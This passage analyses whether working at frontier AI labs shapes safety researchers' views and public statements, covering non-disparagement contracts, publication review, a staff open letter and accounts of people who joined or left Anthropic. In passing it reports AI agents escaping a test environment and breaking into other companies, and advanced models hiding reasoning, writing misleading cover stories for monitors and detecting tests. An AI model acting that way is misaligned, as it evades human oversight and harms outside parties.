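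The comparison group matters because everyone's views of AI keep changing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 people forecast how important AI would be to society by 2040, nine months after first answering the same question. On a ten-level scale, the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction. If a researcher had joined a lab during those nine months and raised their forecast by the same amount, someone studying them without a comparison group might have attributed the change to the job.

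The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed getting a job at a lab. They also wanted to work at one, so any influence from that hope should be similar in both groups. People who turned down an offer are less suitable, since they may have declined because they were growing more worried about AI. The researchers would match the groups on their answers to the first survey, their field, their experience and what they had already argued in public. They would need to run that survey well before anyone applied, perhaps when people entered a training fellowship, because the prospect of a job could affect later answers.

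They would also need a better question than "How likely is catastrophe?" Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge each risk twice, first assuming that organizations carried on as usual and then assuming that they took practical precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, the experts' average chance of catastrophe within five years was 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with precautions. Their definition of "catastrophe" includes losses of more than $100 billion, a much lower threshold than extinction, but the method would suit the dispute about moderates. If a recruit's estimate stayed at 40% under business as usual but fell from 20% to 10% with precautions, that person would be as worried about inaction as before but more hopeful about precautions.

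This design measures the effect of the whole job, including the salary, the colleagues and the inside information. To learn which of these mattered, the researchers could also ask participants for short-term forecasts and score them later, as Murphy and colleagues do. If the recruits became both more optimistic and more accurate than the comparison group, inside information would be a plausible explanation. If they became more optimistic but less accurate, the critics would have a stronger case. But skill at predicting next year's test results might not carry over to predicting a catastrophe.

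The study would have to be fairly large. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 recruits and 140 people who did not join a lab to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point employment effect. For a three-point effect, they would need nearly 400 in each group. They would also have to keep surveying recruits who later quit, or the results would cover only those who were content to stay.

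The expert panel is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so some members may change employers during that time. Comparing their answers before and after the change could serve as a pilot at most, because the panel includes so few lab staff. It is too late to survey moderates who have already joined a lab about their views before the move, so the closest substitute is what they wrote about the risk before they were hired.

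## How lab employment affects what researchers say in public

A job at a lab can change how researchers express their beliefs, or keep them quiet, without changing the beliefs themselves. Moderates' writing before and after joining a lab is therefore a good guide to their beliefs only if they write what they think. Readers who know an author's employer can make some allowance for a softened statement, but they can't adjust for essays a researcher decided not to write.

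Silence can mislead the public even when everyone who speaks is honest. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, half of them hopeful about controlling advanced AI and half doubtful. If 40% of the hopeful researchers and 10% of the doubtful ones publish their views, the public hears from 20 hopeful researchers and five doubtful ones, and could conclude that 80% of the lab's safety researchers are hopeful. To correct for this, readers would need to know how much more willing the hopeful researchers are to speak.

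### Contracts that forbid criticism

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). According to the termination papers, staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity that had already vested. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that this equity could be worth millions of dollars.

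Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that suggested he did know.

OpenAI gave way within days, promising former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress. The company said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and release former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual. Quartz reported that OpenAI also said it had never taken equity from anyone, even people who refused to sign. Even if that is true, the threat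 could still have silenced anyone who believed it.

In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion, former employees described the non-disparagement agreements they had signed. One had assumed that OpenAI couldn't possibly mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable, and later learned from lawyers that the agreement was probably unenforceable. This person had already sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with their work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Another had left before any equity vested and so had none to lose. Outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were keeping quiet because of the contract or because they had nothing to say.

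Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had included similar clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, though never with vested equity at stake (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

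The forum user habryka called this a lie because the agreements habryka knew of had plainly forbidden people to mention them. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, reported that Anthropic had since lifted it completely.

Anthropic's terms put less pressure on people than OpenAI's did, because severance is extra money that a departing employee can turn down, while OpenAI threatened pay that people had already earned. The secrecy did similar damage in both cases, because readers who don't know that someone has promised not to criticize a company can't take that into account when they interpret the person's silence. These clauses mainly affected people who had left, but former employees are among the few who can contradict what a lab or its current employees say about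 it.

California has since limited what such contracts can do. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most capable models may not prevent certain employees from reporting serious dangers or punish them for doing so. The Act covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic already had one in 2024 for breaches of its own safety policy.

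The Act protects reports to officials and managers, but not essays or interviews. It would help an engineer who discovered that a lab had hidden a dangerous test result, but it would do much less for a researcher who had come to think that none of the field's methods will work on far more capable AI. That researcher has an opinion but no specific danger to report, and the dispute about moderates is mostly about such opinions.

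### Review before publication

Labs also read their employees' work before it is published. In 2020 Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they studied subjects such as face analysis. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carries the same story, lists other topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's services.

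In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about the systems that recommend content on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean they should "hide from the real challenges". Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* quotes Reuters' description of a draft that raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published version sounded less worried, and someone who read only that version could not have known that the tone had changed. Google declined to comment.

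In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others that contained sensitive information about the company's Gemini models or compared them unfavorably with competitors.

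A lab may block a paper to keep a working safety method from rivals, which makes the public record look bleaker than the one inside the lab. Blocking a paper to suppress an unflattering comparison has the opposite effect, making the public record look better than it should.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in late 2025, after departures from its economic research team. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that unnamed insiders and experts thought the company had grown more cautious about publishing work on the economic downsides of AI. Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company's research covers both "where benefits are emerging" and where disruption may arise. Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can study disruption and still have trouble publishing its most negative findings.

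None of these disputes was about whether people can control advanced AI. They suggest that reviewers may object when a finding embarrasses the company, but a paper on job losses or YouTube's recommendations embarrasses it in a different way from a paper arguing that alignment is hard. The labs publish many papers arguing that alignment is hard. Outsiders can't tell whether the labs hold back more of these papers than they publish without a list of the papers that reviewers changed or rejected.

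Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI, gave a milder account in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he complained that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that it had become hard "to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and still thought some constraints were reasonable.

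Brundage is a credible witness because the essay is otherwise friendly to OpenAI, recommending it as a place to work for most people who have the chance. The essay also states flatly that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for such AI, and adds that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. Brundage was still an employee when the essay appeared, but left a few days later.

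### Informal pressures

An employee may keep quiet even if no reviewer would object. Brundage mentions a lack of time, which may explain a lot of silence. A safety researcher with a demanding job can easily go a year without writing about whether the whole approach makes sense, because nobody has asked them to. A shortage of time doesn't obviously favour optimists or pessimists. But if the researcher publishes only on methods the lab is trying, readers will see a series of partial successes and never learn what the researcher thinks of the larger question.

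Confidentiality restricts researchers most on the subjects they know best. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. Their complaint, if true, would explain the lack of detail, but without more information readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

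Optimists have the same problem. The defence that lab staff have seen the newest systems and outsiders haven't is much less persuasive when the staff can't say what they saw.

Loyalty is harder to document because people rarely admit that it influenced them. Brundage comes close, writing that "it is difficult to be impartial about an organization" when you work with its people every day. Someone who thinks a colleague's project is hopeless will probably tell the colleague privately first, and may then feel no need to say so in public.

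Employees also know that others will take their remarks for the company's, and some who commented on the July 2026 letter described below tried to prevent this. A Google scientist noted that the signature was "in a personal capacity", and a Meta project manager added a disclaimer about not speaking for the company. Brundage says that people often dismiss industry warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype. Researchers who expect their warnings to be called marketing and their reassurances to be called self-interested may reasonably decide not to offer either.

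### Staff who spoke publicly

Many lab employees have nevertheless said alarming things in public. On 28 July 2026 a large group of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

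*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list from that day, which has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's employee counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

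Signing the letter took little courage at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it almost immediately. That week Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies.

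The letter is therefore good evidence that staff at these companies can warn about AI in terms their leaders accept, but much weaker evidence that they can contradict those leaders. Even with that much official approval, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

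Mowshowitz supports the letter and thinks it said about as much as it could without losing signatures, but he notes that it avoids spelling out the full threat. Nate Soares of MIRI accuses it of "softpedaling". One of his objections concerns the tractability view. The letter says society may need time to "develop security measures", and Soares thinks this phrase leaves readers feeling that ordinary techniques can handle the problem. In his view, no human security measure would hold back an AI that was rapidly improving itself. If Soares is right, some signatories endorsed a more hopeful picture than the one they privately hold. But many moderates presumably signed because they do think security measures will help, and for them the phrase doesn't understate the danger.

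Some signatories added comments that went further than the letter. A Google employee worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. A manager at Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both gave their full names. Another Anthropic employee signed but wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, who has an agreement with Anthropic on public writing, also signed and linked to his own essay on restraining AI development.

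Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, answered critics who suspected the signatories of hyping their products or seeking favourable regulation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he gives the reason for signing as simply agreement with the statement, and vouches for the sincerity of every signatory he knows. His testimony is some evidence of their honesty, though Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests that honest people can still be biased.

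A better test of independence is whether employees will oppose their bosses. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found an example in political donation records. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted the congressional candidate Alex Bores, who supported the right of American states to pass AI safety laws, to lose a primary election in June 2026. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. They publicly opposed their company's president, though they were presumably among its richer employees, for whom angering an executive is less risky. At Anthropic, workers and executives supported the same side, which could mean that they agreed or that nobody wanted to dissent.

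The bluntest statements came in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

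The 10% estimate attracted more attention, but the remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence because it is a statement against interest, made two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), whom Hubinger used to manage, writes that Hubinger sincerely holds the 10% estimate and was working on these problems long before there was money in them.

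Hubinger's willingness to say this is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic silences its safety staff, but the company's leaders were coming to hold similar views. Later that month, Hubinger quoted an essay in which Amodei wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If both are right, the people quoted most often in the press understate the danger they see. But both were describing their own colleagues, and people who work on safety may mostly know colleagues who are worried.

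Here, the job seems to leave people frightened but make them sound calm, which complicates critics' usual assumption that it makes moderates too optimistic. A moderate whose published essays seem complacent to outsiders may be toning down a more pessimistic private view. The remedy for that is to let moderates speak more freely, rather than to lecture them about motivated reasoning.

### What anonymous reports can show

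Journalists can get around some of these pressures by promising sources anonymity. On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some researchers said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

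Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

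A promise of anonymity makes it easier both to be honest and to exaggerate. Mills presumably knows who the sources are and can judge whether they had access to what they described, but readers can't check details that matter for a conflict of interest, such as whether a source holds shares, works on safety or has just lost an argument with a manager. Some sources worked outside the companies.

The report also can't show how common the doubts are. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn counts, so two dozen people would be fewer than one in 600 even if they all worked there. People who are frightened or angry are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think things are going fairly well. "Many employees" is the sources' own estimate of what their colleagues think. Axios had written in September that it had spoken to dozens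 of people inside these companies and found them increasingly worried, but some of them may be the same people, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

The report establishes that some insiders are more pessimistic than what their companies say publicly. It also reveals a disagreement that the surveys were too coarse to detect. Some insiders told Mills that the control problem can be fixed, while others were not convinced and thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Insiders on both sides have access to much the same evidence, and many of them probably hold the same stock.

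## First-hand accounts from people who joined or left

Several people who joined or left Anthropic have explained their decisions at length under their own names, which makes them easier to judge than anonymous sources. Like a medical case report of a single patient, each account can establish that something happens and suggest how, but it can't show how common it is or what would have happened otherwise.

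### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and oversaw its grants for years. When he left for a think tank, he described his work in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, and that work fits the tractability view. Researchers would work out which AI capabilities could lead to a global catastrophe and how to spot them early. Developers would commit in advance to have protections ready by the time those capabilities arrived, or to pause until the protections were ready. Karnofsky didn't think voluntary promises would be enough, and expected that regulation stricter than the companies' own rules would be needed.

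He had ties to the industry long before he took a job in it. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He once roomed with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and he married Dario's sister Daniela, now its president. She owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, where she used to work. Like the other founders, she has promised to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares. If the seven founders' stakes are roughly equal, the 20% she would keep was worth more than $3 billion at the offer price.

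Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its own models. Comparing his writing before and after that date would reveal very little about how the job affected him, because he already had the marriage and the shares. At most, the comparison could show the effect of his salary, new colleagues and inside information. A baseline free of ties to any lab would have to come from before he joined OpenAI's board in 2017, and there was far less evidence about AI to interpret then.

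It is also unclear whether the ties shaped the views, since people who worried about AI early may have become friends because they already agreed. Karnofsky has complained that readers infer from his marriage that he shares Anthropic's position on a particular issue, and says they have been wrong more than once. Thompson's definition supports his complaint, since a conflict of interest doesn't show what someone thinks.

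Karnofsky often opens meetings by mentioning the conflict. His written disclosures have sometimes been less complete. He once left readers to assume that his wife owned a lot of Anthropic equity, and said so explicitly only after a reader raised it. He also disclosed her OpenAI equity then, which he said he should have included from the start. He has declined to give the amounts.

After the Carnegie announcement, a reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it. He answered that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important votes. He added that selling them would hardly help, because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to the company's president. He asked people to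 weigh the conflict for themselves and judge his arguments on their merits.

He also pointed out that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity. The remark about a pause goes against his financial interest, but he risked little by making it because the decision isn't up to him. Whether his policy work also goes against his interest depends on the alternative. Rules that let labs keep building until warning signs appear would cost shareholders something compared with no rules at all, but would save them a great deal compared with an immediate pause.

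The move to Anthropic did change how much influence he had. He had left Open Philanthropy partly so nobody would think he still controlled its grants, and his role at Carnegie gave him no authority over money. Earlier still, he had considered that the conflict might rule out working on AI safety standards. At Anthropic he helps write the rules that could slow the company down. By Thompson's criteria, his conflict became more serious in 2025, though his stake in the company had barely changed.

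### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs about AI behind its grants. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave his reasons and most of the objections he could think of.

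He put the probability that AI would destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working through the details had made him more pessimistic. He still counts as a moderate because he thinks technical work can lower the risk and opposes relying entirely on efforts to halt development.

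He believed that working on Claude's character suited his skills and might be the best way for him to help. He had also written about the labs from a distance for years, and wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas into practice. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because a careful lab can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and tell the public about it. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

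Carlsmith gave an argument against the job itself: most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He found this fairly persuasive but took the job anyway. He also accepted that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

His candour is better evidence that he took care over the decision than that he was free of bias. Motivated reasoners, as Kunda described them, also want a persuasive case, which means answering objections. His candour also gives critics something specific to dispute.

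Before accepting the job, he negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character, so the company has a veto over the subject he now knows most about. He may write freely about everything else, including AI risk and whether it is tractable, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and a lack of time.

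Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic could be something of an echo chamber, since people absorb the beliefs of those around them. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, and felt lucky to have published his own before joining. But he would not promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust the conclusions he might reach later.

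That refusal was reasonable, because a researcher who promised never to agree with colleagues would be promising to ignore whatever they got right. But if Carlsmith does become more hopeful, neither he nor anyone else will easily know whether the evidence or the people around him persuaded him. The post at least makes a change detectable, because it records his views at the time, including his impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. He already had the job when he wrote it, but his reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers came earlier.

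### The exchange about equity

Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. A reader thought this was not enough. Someone who evaluates Claude's character may one day have to say that a model is unsafe to keep training or release, and the reader considered it a basic precaution that this person not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. The reader would also have liked such people to sell their shares in other AI companies, but thought equity in their own employer was much worse because staff have far more influence over its value.

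An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that the equity made almost no difference. The employee had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about the shares while doing so. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that sways them. The employee granted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical and admitted to many other biases, such as the influence of friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. The employee thought equity accounted for a "tiny tiny fraction" of the total pressure.

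The experiments by Moore and colleagues give this some support, since how agents were paid made no clear difference to their bias. But the agents noticed only a small part of that bias, so failing to notice the influence of money is weak evidence that it had none.

Someone else accepted that colleagues might be the bigger source of bias but argued that a researcher should still turn down the equity, and also have a plan for resisting colleagues' influence, because a large bias doesn't make a smaller one harmless. The good that the money could do might justify keeping the shares, and the employee, who intended to put the money to good use, had relied on this too.

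One participant wondered whether anyone was right for the job if owning shares could sway their judgment when human survival was at stake. The reply was that it would rarely be obvious that survival was at stake. People can barely measure AI risk, and even honourable people rationalize when the facts are ambiguous. The experiments on assigned roles suggest something similar. A researcher is much more likely to have to decide whether a slightly worrying test result justifies another month's delay than to face a clear choice between money and humanity.

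The participants also discussed whether giving up shares would make a warning more credible. A warning from someone who still owns equity goes against that person's financial interest, but the public may not see it that way, since many people take talk of extinction for a sales pitch. Such a warning might be more persuasive inside the company, because an employee who asks colleagues to accept a loss can point out that they will all share it. Some thought Carlsmith had a stronger reason to refuse equity than most staff, because the public might one day need to trust him in particular.

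In his reply, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that critics usually treat as one. Owning shares could distort his judgment of whether a model is safe. Even if it didn't, it could give him a reason to act against that judgment, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. Refusing equity would do much to solve both problems, though he noted that people can also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

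He weighed this against the donations he could make, security, freedom to choose his later work, and the ability to help his family or raise children. He acknowledged that he cared about some of these for his own sake. For now he would accept the equity and the conflict of interest it created, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares if his role or the situation changed enough.

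The plan's weakness is that he will decide later whether to give up the shares, when he will own more of them. The reader's proposal would have avoided this by having him decide before he had anything to lose. But he is open about his reasons, which makes his account more useful than one that mentioned only charity.

Carlsmith also considered having labs pay all safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay equal to that of other researchers. A large pay cut would make safety work less attractive than building more capable models. He thought this would matter to many strong researchers, who care somewhat about safety but also about money. Equal pay in cash would remove the direct link between their income and the share price, although their jobs would still depend on the company.

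### What Carlsmith has written since

Carlsmith returned to the subject as an Anthropic employee in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, again speaking only for himself. He still argues that the world should make itself able to slow or stop AI development. If humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, he writes, then people who rule out a slowdown are in effect planning to die in those futures.

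The essay also weakens a common defence of the labs, that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing can therefore lower the risk if the rival is already rushing, but raises it if the rival is holding back. Whether to race depends on what each side expects of the other, and two sides that assume the worst can bring about a race that neither wanted. Carlsmith cautions that some competitors may rush whatever anyone else does.

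Carlsmith thinks it would be reasonable for a single country to make it illegal for a developer to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, which he says is "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". Such a law could delay his own employer's products, so this too is a statement against interest.

There is no clear shift in what he has published, though a critic might see his reservations about international limits on AI as an early sign of convergence with his colleagues' views. He worries that such limits could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments, and he allows that these costs might outweigh the benefits of the available limits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Before joining, he guessed that he would put more emphasis on misalignment, relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism,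 than most people at Anthropic did. But he said in the same post that he cared about authoritarianism too, and he had already warned that restraint could lead to concentrated power.

He also did not sign a call to prohibit superintelligence. When a reader asked why, he said he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had doubts about a condition in the text requiring strong public support, and had not had time to think those doubts through. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the call, so working at a lab doesn't by itself explain why he didn't.

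In a March 2026 lecture at Yale Law School, Carlsmith said he had helped write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave (Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). His frank opinion of how well that document works would be the best evidence of whether his job at Anthropic has affected his judgment, but Anthropic has to approve what he writes on that subject.

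### Three people who left in 2026

Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026 and is the closest to a moderate of the three. Benton warns that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than people, and blames competition for pushing every lab to spend too little on safety. Benton says many safety researchers at the labs want to do the right thing but feel trapped. If their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and if it continues, the researchers may take part in enormous harm.

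Benton is still hopeful about some of the technical work and thinks people can build the mechanisms needed to manage the pace of AI progress, but sees a lack of political will and of legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. Benton doubts that political will can develop while outsiders can't see what happens inside the labs, and left for METR to work on independent assessment. The departure is therefore evidence that Benton lost confidence in unsupervised companies, and much weaker evidence that Benton lost confidence in alignment research. The essay doesn't mention Benton's equity or describe what Benton believed before joining, so readers can't tell whether the job changed Benton's views.

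Benton also has an interest in the proposed remedy, because Benton calls for companies to submit to independent assessments and now works at METR, which carries out such assessments. Benton's belief may have led to the new job, or the job may strengthen the belief. Critics find the same ambiguity in moderates who join frontier labs.

Jacob Coxon is a poor example of a safety researcher who joined a lab because the danger seemed manageable, since he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he resigned after only four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

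He still owned equity in OpenAI. His central warning, that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, ran against his financial interest because it could hardly help those shares. But his remark that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" suited that interest, because OpenAI's shareholders would like people to believe it.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models detecting when someone is testing them had become "a daily fact" of the work. His admission that he had seen no such compromise makes the rest of his account more believable, since an angry former employee might have claimed more, but it also limits what the account can establish. The account is largely a forecast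 about how competition will affect a company where he had spent four months.

Shaya Zarkesh stayed longer, from October 2024 until about August 2026. Zarkesh first researched how to train AI to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure, so Zarkesh isn't a clear example of a moderate either. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, gives the most direct description of motivated reasoning by anyone who has left a lab. Some of Zarkesh's shares had presumably vested under the six-month rule that Coxon described. If Zarkesh kept them, the criticism went against Zarkesh's financial interest.

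Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that their altruism causes the problem. Someone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its rivals has a moral reason to keep it ahead, and can then excuse compromises on safety as necessary for that goal. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

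This reasoning depends on a low opinion of everyone else. Employees who came to trust OpenAI more would find it harder to justify helping Anthropic race, and might have to consider that work they were proud of may have done harm. Zarkesh, who found that prospect deeply unsettling, had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world before resigning, but writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

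Zarkesh's letter supports the Anthropic employee who ranked social pressure above equity, because the motive it describes is wanting to be a good person among good people. Coxon noticed the same suspicion of rivals but had different financial interests, so equity is unlikely to explain why the two agree. But the bias Zarkesh describes concerns whether competitors can be trusted and whether Anthropic's existence helps. An employee could be badly wrong about both and still be right about how hard alignment is. Zarkesh doesn't report having been too hopeful about controlling AI.

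Zarkesh's change of mind also has more than one possible explanation. Distance from Anthropic may have made an old bias visible. But Zarkesh spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and may have picked up the views of this new circle, as Carlsmith feared he himself might do at Anthropic. People who quit on principle have a decision to defend as well, and it is more comfortable for them to believe that the company they left had gone wrong.

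One of Zarkesh's examples is Anthropic's removal of a promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky had joined the company to work on. Whatever role he played in the change, it shows why his conflict of interest matters. Dropping the promise could be a sensible response to rivals who would race ahead regardless, or a concession to commercial pressure. Neither outsiders nor someone whose family has billions of dollars at stake can easily tell which.

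### Those who stay

Zarkesh observes that few people leave Anthropic. Even fewer publish an essay about leaving, and they probably aren't typical. A researcher who thought hard about bias, found none and went back to work has little reason to write about it. Someone whose reasoning is badly biased has even less, because they don't see the problem. The people who admit to motivated reasoning will therefore mostly be those who have left, whether or not it is common among those who stay.

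Even some people who leave explain very little. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and would be a more relevant case than Coxon or Zarkesh. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't specify why he was leaving, so people can attribute his resignation to money, politics or alignment, depending on what they already suspect.

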